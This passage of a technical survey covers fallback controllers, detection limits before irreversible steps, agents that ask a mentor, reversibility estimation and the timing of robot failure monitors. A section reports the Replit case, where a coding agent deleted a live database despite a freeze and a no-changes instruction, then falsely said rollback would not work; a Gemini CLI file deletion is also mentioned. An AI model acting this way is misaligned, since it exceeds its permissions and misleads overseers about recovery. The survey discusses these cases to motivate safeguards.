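The Japanese X-ray satellite Hitomi broke up in March 2016 after its fallback used the wrong settings. Its control system had measured a rotation that wasn't happening and set the satellite spinning to cancel it. The satellite eventually switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. According to Spaceflight 101's *Cutting Corners & Lack of Operational Protocols doomed Japan’s Hitomi Observatory*, the switch came several hours later than it would have with properly configured safety systems, but thrusters could still have recovered the satellite easily.

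Instead, the thrusters made it spin faster. Spaceflight Now's *Attitude control failures led to break-up of Japanese astronomy satellite* explains that controllers had changed the thruster settings a month earlier because extending a 6-metre structure had changed the satellite's mass distribution. The new settings were wrong. The satellite switched to safe mode late, but still early enough for correctly set thrusters to recover it, so an earlier alarm alone wouldn't have fixed the problem.

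### Faults that affect the fallback too

Some faults affect only the main controller, while others affect the fallback as well. For the warehouse robot, whose fallback is to brake near the dock, they divide up like this:

| Fault | Effect on the fallback |
|---|---|
| Bug in the driving software | None |
| Wrong reward model | None, unless the same model defines which states are unsafe |
| Less grip than expected | Braking takes longer, so the switch comes too late |
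| Distance sensor reads too high | The switch comes late or never |
| Computer runs behind schedule | The brakes engage late |

Separate hardware protects the fallback from some of these faults but not all. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) describes BlueBox, a Simplex design that runs the verified controller on isolated hardware, and notes that BlueBox doesn't address false sensor readings or timing faults. Abdi and colleagues point out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the backup and the decision module run in every control cycle. The drone crashes in Desai and colleagues' simulations happened because the backup ran late.

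Duplicating a component doesn't help if both copies fail for the same reason. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor, which are less likely to fail together. For example, a shiny floor might cause the same error in two identical laser sensors but not affect an ultrasonic one.

Agents that plan with a learned model of the world have a similar problem when the planner and the model share an error. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues that these agents need a backup and a condition for switching to it, as well as an alarm. Designers must separately establish that the observations are trustworthy, that the safety system has the authority to intervene, and that it can respond before the hazard causes harm.

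### Proving the fallback for more models

One response is to let the main controller plan with a small set of models but prove the fallback safe for a larger set that includes them. The robot could plan its route assuming a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, with a fallback that works for any deceleration of at least 1. An alarm that refutes the small set doesn't refute the larger one, so the fallback keeps its guarantee. The drawback is that the fallback must allow 2 metres for braking instead of 0.5.

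*Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a simulated drone. Six quantities, including the drone's mass and air resistance, are uncertain within known limits, and the backup has to work for every combination of values. The software uses its best current estimates to predict the drone's path under the backup, then adds a margin for errors in those estimates. The margin shrinks as flight data improves the estimates.

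In the test, a drone about 59% heavier than its standard model specified had to approach a wall without flying too low. The new method kept the drone safe, but a safety filter that relied on the standard model intervened too late, and the drone dropped below the minimum height.

The remaining assumption is that the truth lies within the chosen limits. If it doesn't, the error margins are too small from the start. On an oily floor that allows only 0.5 metres per second squared of braking, the warehouse robot would begin braking 2 metres from the edge and go over it at 1.4 metres per second. Wider limits reduce this risk but can make the margin so large that no state counts as safe. To avoid this, Daş and colleagues suggest predicting less far ahead or starting with narrower limits, but narrower limits are more likely to exclude the truth.

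The method also assumes that the unknown quantities stay fixed. If the drone picked up a parcel after the estimates had narrowed, the drone's new mass could be within the original limits but outside the current error bounds.

### RSimplex

Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, start from the observation that physical damage changes how a machine responds to commands, so the recoverable states calculated for the healthy machine may no longer be correct. They describe the machine by

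rate of change of the state = Ax + Bu + f(x, t)

where x is the state, u is the command, A and B come from the known model, and f is everything the model leaves out. RSimplex adds an uncertainty monitor, which estimates f by comparing the machine's actual motion with the motion that the model predicts for the same command. The system switches to the backup if the estimate is larger than a healthy machine could produce, or if the state is about to leave the recoverable set.

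The backup then adjusts its commands to cancel as much of f as it can. Wang and colleagues prove that this keeps the machine within a fixed distance of the path that an ideal, undamaged machine would follow. They calculate the recoverable states for the ideal machine and shrink that set by the same distance. Together, several backups with different settings can cover a larger set.

In simulations of an aircraft's pitch control, the monitor detected a physical fault within 0.2 seconds in 99.9% of 5,000 runs. It missed a fault that vibrated too fast for its filter, though the check on the recoverable set would still trigger the backup.

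The monitor also didn't react when the main controller sent random commands, because the aircraft responded to those commands as the model predicted. Such a monitor can therefore help distinguish a software fault from a physical one, but the physical faults it detects are also the ones most likely to affect the fallback.

RSimplex needs a known upper limit on f for every possible fault. If a fault exceeds the limit, the machine may stray further from the ideal path than the margin allows and leave the safe region. The method also assumes that faults don't follow one another too quickly and that no sensors or actuators fail. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) lists related designs for other kinds of error, including Net-Simplex, which handles network delays but also needs an upper limit on them.

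RSimplex might not save the warehouse robot on a dusty floor. Its proofs place no limit on the strength of the backup's commands, but the robot's tyres have limited grip, and once they are sliding, a stronger braking command doesn't help.

### Recoverable states that depend on the situation

A system can also update its set of recoverable states as conditions change. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) does this for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. Whether the backup can bring the robot back depends on how sharply the path bends.

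Before deployment, they divide the possible bends into narrow ranges and calculate the recoverable states for each. While driving, the robot estimates which bends it could meet during a recovery. It treats a state as recoverable only if the backup can recover from it for all of those bends. This usually allows more states than a single set that covers every possible bend, so the main controller can keep driving for longer.

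The method chooses among conditions that the designers anticipated. It offers no guarantee if a bend is sharper than any they included or if the robot underestimates a bend. It also relies on the equations of motion, and that reliance was a serious weakness in the tests.

Jäger and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into the main controller and left the backup intact. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the calculations, it was enough to check the robot's predicted state 0.05 seconds ahead. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from its path. They then drove the real robot around circular tracks, with one or both of two backups available:

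| How far ahead the module checked | Times a backup took over | Violations of the 1-metre limit | Largest distance from path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The equations leave out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Predicting further ahead made the module switch earlier, which gave the backup enough room to cope with these effects. But Jäger and colleagues found the 0.75-second setting by trial and error, without a proof, and a different surface might need a longer time.

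### Slowing down early

Slowing down while there is still plenty of room is a fallback that depends less on the models. Stopping distance depends on the square of speed, so a robot travelling at 0.5 metres per second instead of 2 can stop in the same distance with a sixteenth of the grip. If the warehouse robot reaches the last 0.5 metres at that speed, it can still stop even if the floor's grip limits braking to 0.25 metres per second squared.

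Slowing down still assumes that the robot can measure its speed, that it has enough grip to slow down in time, and that going slowly is safe. If the robot starts slowing too late, this fails for the same reason as an emergency stop. A speed limit near the dock is therefore safer than waiting for an alarm. A kerb at the edge would rely even less on the models, provided it was strong enough to stop the robot.

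Slowing down also gives a system time to learn a new model. *SL1-Simplex* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2020) describes a backup for self-driving vehicles that stores models for familiar surfaces and learns a new one when the surface is unfamiliar. In one test, a simulated one-fifth-scale truck was driving on grass at 10 metres per second when it detected snow ahead. Seven metres before the snow, it slowed to 1 metre per second. It used its first 2 seconds on the snow to learn a model, and with that model it sped up to 3.9 metres per second.

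The truck doesn't recalculate its control command during those 2 seconds, because it has no reliable model to base one on. At 1 metre per second, it travels only 2 metres in that time. Mao and colleagues assume that its sensors always detect a change of surface in advance. If they missed the snow, the truck could travel up to 20 metres before it had a new model. Even then, the data was only enough for the required accuracy with 70% confidence.

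### What to do when the cause is unknown

An alarm with an unknown cause is a good reason to start the safest available fallback immediately, but not to assume it will work. In particular, the system shouldn't use the recoverable states calculated before the alarm to decide how long it can wait.

Suppose the alarm sounds when the warehouse robot is on the dusty floor, 3 metres from the edge of the dock. According to the refuted models, the robot needs only 0.9 metres to stop, including the brakes' lag, so it could spend a second diagnosing the fault. In fact, it stops 0.6 metres from the edge if it brakes immediately, but goes over at about 1.7 metres per second if it waits a second.

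If several fallbacks are available, the system should choose one whose proof covers a wider set of models that the evidence hasn't contradicted. If no such fallback exists, one that needs few assumptions is better than one that relies on precise predictions. A fallback that could cause serious harm, like Hitomi's thrusters, needs more caution. The system should monitor its effects and stop it if it is making things worse. On Hitomi, checking whether the spin was slowing might have revealed that the thruster settings were wrong.

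The system also shouldn't return control to the main controller just because the state looks recoverable again, since the test for recoverability may depend on the refuted models. Someone has to find the cause or replace the models first. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) recommends that engineers check detection errors, response delays and the feasibility of recovery together after any change to the controller, monitor or backup. A new model of the floor, for example, changes both the readings that should trigger an alarm and the distance at which the robot has to brake.

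## What if the irreversible step comes before the evidence?

If the evidence comes only after the irreversible step, no detector can reliably raise the alarm in time, so the agent has to ask someone before it acts. A robot that slows down early gets more readings before it reaches the edge of a dock. But a software agent about to run a delete command may get no warning beforehand, because its observations so far can fit its models perfectly whether or not the deletion will be a disaster.

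### A limit on every detector

Suppose an agent makes n observations before the last moment when an alarm could still stop the step. Each observation gives an average of k nats of evidence that its models are wrong, where k is the Kullback-Leibler divergence used earlier for detection delay. Let p be the chance that a detector raises the alarm in time if the models are wrong, and q its chance of a false alarm over the same n observations if they are right. However clever the detector is,

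p − q ≤ √(nk/2)

This is a version of Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory. Its proof has two steps.

First, an alarm can't carry more evidence than the observations behind it. Take all the sequences of observations that set off the alarm. If the models are wrong, the average evidence in those sequences is at least ln(p/q). (The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. Apply this to the ratio f₀/f₁, whose average over those sequences is at most q/p.) By the same argument, the average evidence in the sequences that don't set off the alarm is at least ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]. Weighting each average by how often its case occurs gives

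p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ nk

Second, the left-hand side is at least 2(p − q)². With q fixed, the left-hand side minus 2(p − q)² is zero at p = q, and so is its slope in p. The second derivative of this difference with respect to p is 1/[p(1 − p)] − 4, which is never negative because p(1 − p) is at most 1/4. The difference therefore never falls below zero. So 2(p − q)² ≤ nk, and rearranging gives the limit.

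The proof also holds when the observations depend on one another. In that case, k is the most evidence that any one observation adds, on average, to those before it.

If a detector gets four observations with 0.01 nats each and has a 1% chance of a false alarm, √(nk/2) is about 0.14, so it can catch at most about 15% of cases. It usually catches far fewer. The warehouse robot's monitor would get 0.01 nats per reading if the wheel fault shifted the average by 0.14 standard deviations instead of 1. For that fault, the table compares the Pinsker limit with the best possible detector, which knows exactly what the fault looks like.

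| Observations before the step | Pinsker limit | Best possible detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 15% | 2% |
| 100 | 72% | 18% |
| 1,100 | No limit | 99% |

With no observations, the detection probability p can't exceed the false-alarm probability q, so detection is no better than chance. A detector could still catch half of all faults, but only by raising a false alarm half the time. For a pessimistic agent, as with detection delay, k is measured from the model in its uncertainty set that is closest to the truth.

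An agent can sometimes get around the limit by doing a safe test first. For example, a vehicle at the top of an icy hill can brake gently while the ground is still level, which gives it strong evidence about grip before it descends. But many steps have no safe test, and an agent can't learn by trial and error when a mistake is permanent, so it has to get the information from somebody who already has it.

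### Asking a mentor

In Plaut and colleagues' model, an agent goes through T rounds. In each round, it observes the situation and then either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the probability of getting through all T rounds without a catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize it.

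Most learning theory adds payoffs instead, and requires only that the average loss per round shrinks to zero. By that standard, one fatal mistake in a million rounds is negligible. Multiplying payoffs is a much stricter standard. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 in every round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds.

The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to shrink to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, they suggest it may be better to avoid that application.

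The agent also needs some way to apply an answer to a new situation. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If x is the current situation and x′ is one the agent has already asked about, then

| payoff in x of the mentor's action for x − payoff in x of the mentor's action for x′ | ≤ L × distance between x and x′

where L is a constant. If L is 0.1 and the two situations are 0.05 apart, reusing the old answer adds at most half a percentage point to the chance of catastrophe.

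### Why a few questions may not be enough

Even with this assumption, an agent that rarely asks the mentor for help can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove this for every agent whose share of rounds spent asking shrinks to zero as T grows. For each such agent, there are environments in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls towards zero, even if the agent knows L and all the situations in advance.

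In the proof, situations are random points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into equal sections. The agent has two possible actions. In each section, one is perfectly safe, while the other is slightly risky in the middle and becomes safe towards the ends. Because both actions are safe at the boundaries, knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in the next, so an agent that has never asked in a section can only guess.

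Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections, so it guesses in about 900,000 rounds and is wrong in about half of them. Each wrong guess has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the average chance is 1 in 40,000. But after 450,000 wrong guesses, the chance that the agent has avoided catastrophe is only about 1 in 77,000.

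The number of sections has to fall between the number of questions and the number of rounds. If there were as many sections as rounds, the risks would be so small that the agent could guess wrong every time and still have about a 78% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If there were fewer sections than questions, the agent could ask a question in every section.

### When the agent can learn the mentor's policy

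The outlook is much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues use two standard measures of simplicity. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent who chooses the situations can force on the best possible learner. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. A finite Littlestone dimension is enough by itself, while a finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are random and not too concentrated. In the impossible case above, neither dimension is finite, because the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

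The algorithm has two parts. The first is Hedge, a standard learning method that gives each candidate policy a weight and reduces the weights of policies whose actions differ from the mentor's. To identify those policies, the agent asks the mentor what to do in a small, randomly chosen share of rounds. The second part makes the agent ask before acting if the mentor has never recommended the proposed action in a similar enough situation.

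Hedge limits the number of wrong actions, and the familiarity check limits the risk from each one. Together they make both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help shrink to zero. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe therefore approaches the mentor's.

### Getting work done when mistakes are permanent

This guarantee covers only catastrophe, but most agents also have to perform a task. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend it to Markov decision processes in which the agent has to earn reward, some transitions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. They illustrate the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action permanently leads to high reward and another to low reward.

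Some earlier guarantees compare the agent with the best policy from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent in Hell then counts as a success, because no policy could do better from there. The follow-up compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and chooses their own actions. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is nearly maximal.

The agent uses a distance rule to decide when to ask:

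1. A default learning algorithm proposes an action for the current state.
2. The agent looks through its recorded answers for the closest state in which the mentor chose the same action.
3. If that state is further away than a set threshold, or there is no such state, the agent asks, takes the mentor's action and records the answer.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

Plaut and colleagues prove that the total reward lost is at most T + 1 times the bound on the agent's regret in the catastrophe problem. Since that bound shrinks to zero, the average loss per round does too. The number of questions grows roughly as T to the power (2m + 1)/(2m + 2), where m is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Leaving out constant factors, a million rounds would require:

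| Dimensions | Questions | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 530,000 | 53% |
| 100 | 930,000 | 93% |

A robot's camera input has far more than 100 dimensions unless something compresses the images first. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded mentor decisions could greatly reduce the number of questions.

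The rule also requires the agent to measure distances between states perfectly, which is about as hard as recognising every unfamiliar situation. Unlike a misspecification alarm, the rule doesn't have to wait for evidence that something has gone wrong. But it fails if a dangerous situation looks the same as a safe one. If black ice and dry tarmac produce identical sensor readings, the distance between them is zero and the vehicle drives on without asking. The local generalization assumption excludes this case, so a designer has to check that the sensors can distinguish dangerous situations from safe ones.

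### A pessimistic agent that defers

Cohen and Hutter give their pessimistic agent a mentor too, but it decides when to ask by comparing values instead of distances. At each step, it calculates Y, the worst-case value of its best plan on a scale from 0 to 1. It then picks one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, favouring those it believes more strongly, and calculates X, the value of following that mentor in that world. It defers to the real mentor if

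X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0

where Z is a new random number each time, for example between 0 and 2. If X is 0.8 and Y is 0.5, the agent defers with a probability of 15%.

The second condition, Y = 0, helps protect against irreversible steps. For any event that has never happened, the agent's class includes a model that matches the true world until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. Past observations can't contradict that model, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps planning against it. Any plan that causes the event is then worth zero in the worst case. The agent chooses another plan if one is worth more than zero, and otherwise lets the mentor decide. The agent can therefore avoid a disaster without any evidence of what it would be like.

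Over time, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. The proof doesn't show how long this takes. The guarantee also doesn't cover catastrophes that the mentor causes.

Both approaches need a known class of policies that contains the mentor's. Cohen and Hutter's agent also needs a class of world-models that contains the true world. Plaut and colleagues' agent doesn't need a world-model, but it does need local generalization. A class containing the mentor's policy may be easier to find than one containing the true world, since a surgeon's rule for when to operate can be much simpler than a full model of the patient. Both approaches also assume that the mentor answers before the agent has to act.

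### Learning which steps are irreversible

An agent could ask fewer questions if it knew which steps it could undo. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) define an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability, under any policy, of returning to the state in which the agent took the action. This is hard to calculate, so they estimate it from the order in which events happen.

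Grinsztajn and colleagues train a neural network to put pairs of observations in the order they occurred. If the network assigns a very high probability to one order, the software treats the change as irreversible. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a glass and a rubber ball. A glass that falls off a table and shatters is always on the table before it is on the floor. A ball bounces back up, so it may be at table height before or after it is on the floor.

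They prove that this measure is at least half the true degree of reversibility under the agent's current policy. A very low score therefore means that the agent is unlikely to get back under that policy, though another policy might manage it. If the agent takes every available action with a probability above ρ, a score below ρᴷ/2 proves that no policy can reliably undo the action within K steps. But this threshold shrinks quickly as K grows. They show a push in the box-pushing puzzle game Sokoban that takes 17 moves to undo. With ρ at 0.1, the score would have to be below 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ to rule out a reversal of that length, and no neural network is that precise.

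The agent can use the estimate as a penalty or as a filter. With a penalty, it can still take an irreversible step if the reward is high enough. This suits Sokoban, where Ferret estimates that only about 1% of actions are irreversible but about half of all levels require at least one. An agent with the penalty solved nearly all of 1,000 levels. The filter rejects any action that seems too hard to reverse and makes the agent choose again. In a test where walking on grass permanently spoiled it, an agent with the filter learned to reach its goal without spoiling any.

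That agent did no damage because Grinsztajn and colleagues had already trained the estimator on the paths of another agent, which moved at random. They also trained the filter to balance a pole, using random attempts that lasted an average of 20 steps. The filter then kept the pole up for as long as 50,000 steps, but only after learning from many falls, which are acceptable in a simulation. If nobody has ever taken a particular step, the estimator has no examples of it and has to generalise from steps that may be quite different.

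Later work tries to fix other weaknesses. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the original method for looking only at events close together in time and using a single threshold everywhere. It replaces the network with a running estimate of how often the agent returns to an earlier state, and adds a way to undo bad steps. The estimate still comes from the agent's own experience. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to judge whether the agent's current state is irreversible. If it is, the agent has already taken the irreversible step, so asking for help can't prevent it.

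Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, point out another problem with using the order of events. Once an object has fallen out of a robot's reach and come to rest, successive observations are identical, just as they are for an object resting safely on the table, so their order can't show which object the robot can still retrieve. Their benchmark instead uses a simulator to save the state, attempt a recovery and then restore the saved state. They used this method to label 44.9 million transitions, of which 28.3% were irreversible failures. The method doesn't carry over to a real robot, which can't return its surroundings to a saved state.

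They also built a safety layer that takes over when recovery looks unlikely. In a simple navigation task with a small trap, it cut the share of runs that ended in the trap from 63% to zero. With a much larger trap, it made almost no difference (88% against 89%), but a version that used the simulator's answers avoided the trap every time.

In a second task, a robot arm pushed a cube near the edge of a table. Given one case that would end in a fall and one that wouldn't, the learned estimator ranked them correctly about 98% of the time in the hardest setting. But the cube still fell in about 95% of runs, with or without the safety layer, and even when the safety layer used the simulator's answers. The cube started close to the edge and was already sliding outwards, and the arm couldn't reach round to block it, so even correct predictions came after the recovery deadline.

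An agent with a reliable model of what its actions do can check whether an action is reversible without trial and error. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) describes a test for planning software. The planner calculates a lower limit on the cost of getting back to a state where it could take the action again. If that limit exceeds the budget, the action can't be reversed within the budget. The result can be wrong if the model is wrong. For example, an agent whose model wrongly includes a backup system will classify a deletion as reversible.

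### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's AI coding agent deleted a live company database, wiping the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was testing the agent and had declared a freeze on changes to the live system. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent had instructions to make no more changes without explicit permission, and Lemkin discovered the deletion on the ninth day of his test.

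The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the system, wouldn't work. This was wrong, and he recovered the data. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback also reverses database changes. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked after its queries came back empty. This explanation is weak evidence about the real cause, especially since the agent had just given him false information about the rollback.

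A monitor that waited for signs of missing data would have been too late to stop the deletion. The freeze didn't stop it either, because it was only an instruction and the agent could still delete the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones and improving its rollback system. It was also working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Separating the databases is particularly useful because an agent with access only to a test copy can't delete the original, even if its reasoning fails.

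Vanlightly, a software engineer, describes a similar case from a few days later, in which Google's Gemini CLI coding agent deleted a user's files.

### Approval, staged deletion and backups

The most direct protection is to require approval before a command runs. The agent proposes a command, and a separate program holds it until a person or a trusted checker approves it, then runs it with a password or key that the agent doesn't have. If the agent has the key itself, it can run the command without approval, as it could during Lemkin's freeze.

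The designer also has to decide which commands need approval. A list of dangerous commands will miss any that nobody thought of. It is safer to list the commands that can run freely, such as those that only read a file, and require approval for everything else. Like the distance rule, this has the drawback of causing many more questions, because the agent asks whenever a step is unfamiliar.

Staged deletion makes the step reversible for a time. When the agent deletes a table, the system hides the table but keeps the data for a fixed period, say a week, before erasing it. The recovery deadline moves from the moment of the command to the end of the week, which gives a monitor time to gather evidence. Suppose an automatic check runs once a minute and gives 0.01 nats of evidence each time, as in the example above. In one day, it makes 1,440 observations, enough for the best possible detector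 to catch over 99% of bad deletions with a 1% chance of a false alarm. Staged deletion works only if the agent can't shorten the period or erase the hidden data.

Backups protect against a wider range of mistakes, including commands that overwrite data instead of deleting it. With hourly backups, the company loses at most an hour of work, plus the time it takes to restore the system. The backups have to be stored where the agent can't delete them, because losing both the database and its backups is irreversible. Engineers should also practise restoring them, so that they know whether a rollback works without relying on the agent's answer.

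Neither staged deletion nor backups can undo a step that takes effect outside the system. If an agent emails customer records to a stranger, the company still has the records, but the stranger now has a copy too. Somebody has to check a command like this before it runs.

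## Do alarms on learned robots and software agents arrive in time?

Alarms on learned robots and software agents often don't arrive in time, at least in the tests published so far. Most monitors on learned robots raise the alarm after failure is already likely, and software agents sometimes do much worse when a system acts on accurate alarms than when it ignores them. The best timing comes from a monitor whose designers measured the last point at which recovery still works and trained the monitor to raise the alarm before then.

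Researchers have started to find the recovery deadline for learned robots by experiment, because there is no formula for it as there was for the braking vehicle. They restore a saved state from a failed run, try a fallback from there and see whether it works.

### Replaying a failure

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) did this for two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. Such models are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Both models controlled a simulated robot arm that had 220 time steps to finish each task.

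The software saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps. It later restored each saved state and ran the rest of the task from it several times, with small random disturbances. The study covers 1,562 original runs, 262 of which failed, and 128,340 restarts.

In some restarts from each saved state, the policy continued as before. In the others, the arm first followed a fixed recovery script in which it froze, put down whatever it was holding, backed away and waited, and then the policy resumed. The script took 20 or 30 steps, which counted towards the 220.

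A state counts as recoverable if the chance of finishing the task in time is at least 50%. The estimate is cautious so that a lucky streak doesn't count. A state needs 3 successes in 4 restarts, or 10 in 16 if the result was close enough to justify more restarts. The last recoverable state in a run is the run's recoverability horizon.

This horizon is a measured version of the recovery deadline, but it is much weaker than a Simplex designer would accept, because the fallback only has to work about half the time. It also concerns finishing the task rather than avoiding harm.

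### The deadline depends on the fallback

| Policy and conditions | Failed runs | Recoverable at some point if the policy continues | Recoverable at some point with the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, altered tasks | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, altered tasks | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, noisy movements | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, noisier movements | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first row, 52 of the 66 failures had no recoverable state if the policy continued. Allowing either option raised the number of recoverable failures from 14 to 34. Neither option could have recovered the other 32 even at the start, so an instant alarm would probably not have saved them.

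The same script made things worse when the robot's movements were noisy. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues don't explain why, but the script takes time and releases the robot's grip whether it is good or bad, so it does more damage when the robot was likely to succeed on its own.

The script also changed the deadline. In the 13 of 66 failures where both options had a horizon, the script's was typically 40 steps later, though in two cases it was earlier. When the policy continued, the typical horizon was step 44 of 220, about 7 steps after the robot first tried to grasp something. In runs where the robot later dropped an object, the horizon came about 34 steps before the drop, so an alarm triggered by the drop would be far too late.

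In a closer study of 20 failures, with 32 restarts from every saved state, the script's chance of success fell and later rose again in 8 of them. For example, an object that rolls out of reach may roll back. The horizon is the last moment when the script has a good chance of success, but that chance may be poor at some earlier moments.

### How late were the alarms?

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested four kinds of monitor. One measured the time since the arm last moved more than a centimetre, and another measured how jerky the commands were. A third sampled several possible movements from π0.5 and measured how much they differed. The last was a trained classifier that took OpenVLA-OFT's internal activity as input.

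When the policy continued, each monitor raised its alarm after the horizon in more than half of the failures that had both an alarm and a horizon. By then, the run would probably fail unless something changed.

The high rate of late alarms reflects the early horizon as much as the monitors' performance. The paper cautions that in each of the OpenVLA-OFT settings, an alarm at a random moment would also have come after the horizon in about 73% of recoverable failures. If the horizon falls at step 60 of 220, for instance, a random alarm has a 73% chance of coming after it. On the altered tasks, the trained classifier's timing was no better than chance.

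Most studies of robot monitors don't measure a deadline at all. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, report how far through a failed run the first alarm comes, as a fraction of the run's length, and count a missed failure as 1. Their monitor checks the current camera image and also predicts where the robot's next proposed movements will lead. Across four simulated settings, its average was 0.405, with a balanced accuracy of 80%. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, so guessing scores 50%.)

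Earliness alone is a poor measure of a monitor. In tests with one policy, Diff-DAgger raised its alarms at 0.163 of the run on average, but its balanced accuracy was only 53%. It was early because it raised alarms on almost everything. With another policy, FIPER had a balanced accuracy of 81%, but its alarms came at 0.812 of the run on average, near the end.

Whether 0.405 is early enough depends on a deadline that nobody measured in those tests. On the altered tasks in *RESCUE*, the typical horizon came between 20% and 41% of the way through the time limit, depending on the policy and the fallback. The comparison is rough because the tasks and policies were different, but it suggests that many of ReAP's alarms would be late. ReAP also ran on a real robot in three tasks, but it recorded alarms without acting on them, so those tests measured how well it recognises failures but not whether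 an alarm would have prevented any.

### Training a monitor to beat the deadline

In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) measured the deadline first. Their robot arm carries an unsecured object on a flat tray and moves as fast as its joints allow. If the object starts to slide, the deadline is the last moment at which an emergency stop can keep it on the tray.

They found that moment by binary search. After a run in which the object fell, they repeated the same motion and stopped the arm halfway to the fall. If the object stayed on, they tried a later stop, and if it fell, an earlier one. They continued until a stop at one time step saved the object and a stop at the next didn't. They did this in simulation and on a physical robot, where someone had to put the object back after every attempt.

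The resulting data covers 5,775 simulated runs and 254 real ones. The researchers trained a neural network to estimate risk from two cameras, the joint speeds and the object's motion relative to the tray. It was trained so that the risk reaches 0.5 exactly at the last moment when stopping is still useful. They scored late alarms as false alarms because they don't help the robot.

On the real robot, one version of the network had a precision of 94%, so about 6% of its alarms were false or late. On average, its alarms came 93% of the way to the deadline. An existing monitor trained only on successful runs raised an alarm on every run it monitored, usually within the first third of the available time.

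An alarm at 93% lets the robot do as much work as possible but leaves very little time to spare. In one motion, the object fell after 0.86 seconds. The deadline was earlier than that, so the remaining 7% was at most 0.06 seconds, and any delay that wasn't present in the tests could use it up.

Shangguan and colleagues used the monitor to slow the arm gradually as the risk rose, rather than waiting until the last moment. In their example, the arm took 1.3 seconds to complete the motion that had failed, compared with 1.2 seconds at full speed and at least 1.8 seconds at a slow speed throughout. This is a single demonstration, but it shows the value of a fallback that can begin before anyone is sure it is needed.

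PREFAIL is good evidence that an alarm can be timely when the network was trained on many examples of the same kind of failure, each with the deadline marked. There would be no such examples for a misspecification that nobody foresaw.

### When the repair takes time

*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated household robot that plans 50 movements at a time and carries them out over 5 seconds, during which its policy receives no new images. If an object slips in that time, the robot carries on as if it were still holding it. CheckVLA predicts what the cameras should show if the planned movements work, and raises an alarm when the actual view differs too much from the prediction. The policy then replaces the rest of the plan.

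The researchers disturbed the robot in 1,080 runs, for example by pushing its base or moving an object. They counted an alarm as timely if the new plan could start while at least one of their repairs would still work. With false alarms in about 5% of successful runs, 77.9% of alarms were timely, typically with 1.3 seconds to spare. When the monitor had no information about the planned movements, only 48.6% were timely, because it couldn't distinguish the effects of the robot's own actions from something going wrong.

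Even so, a single repair rescued only 16.9% of the runs that would otherwise have failed, and caused 2.8% of those that would have succeeded to fail. The deadline is the last moment at which some repair can work, but the chosen repair may not be one that does.

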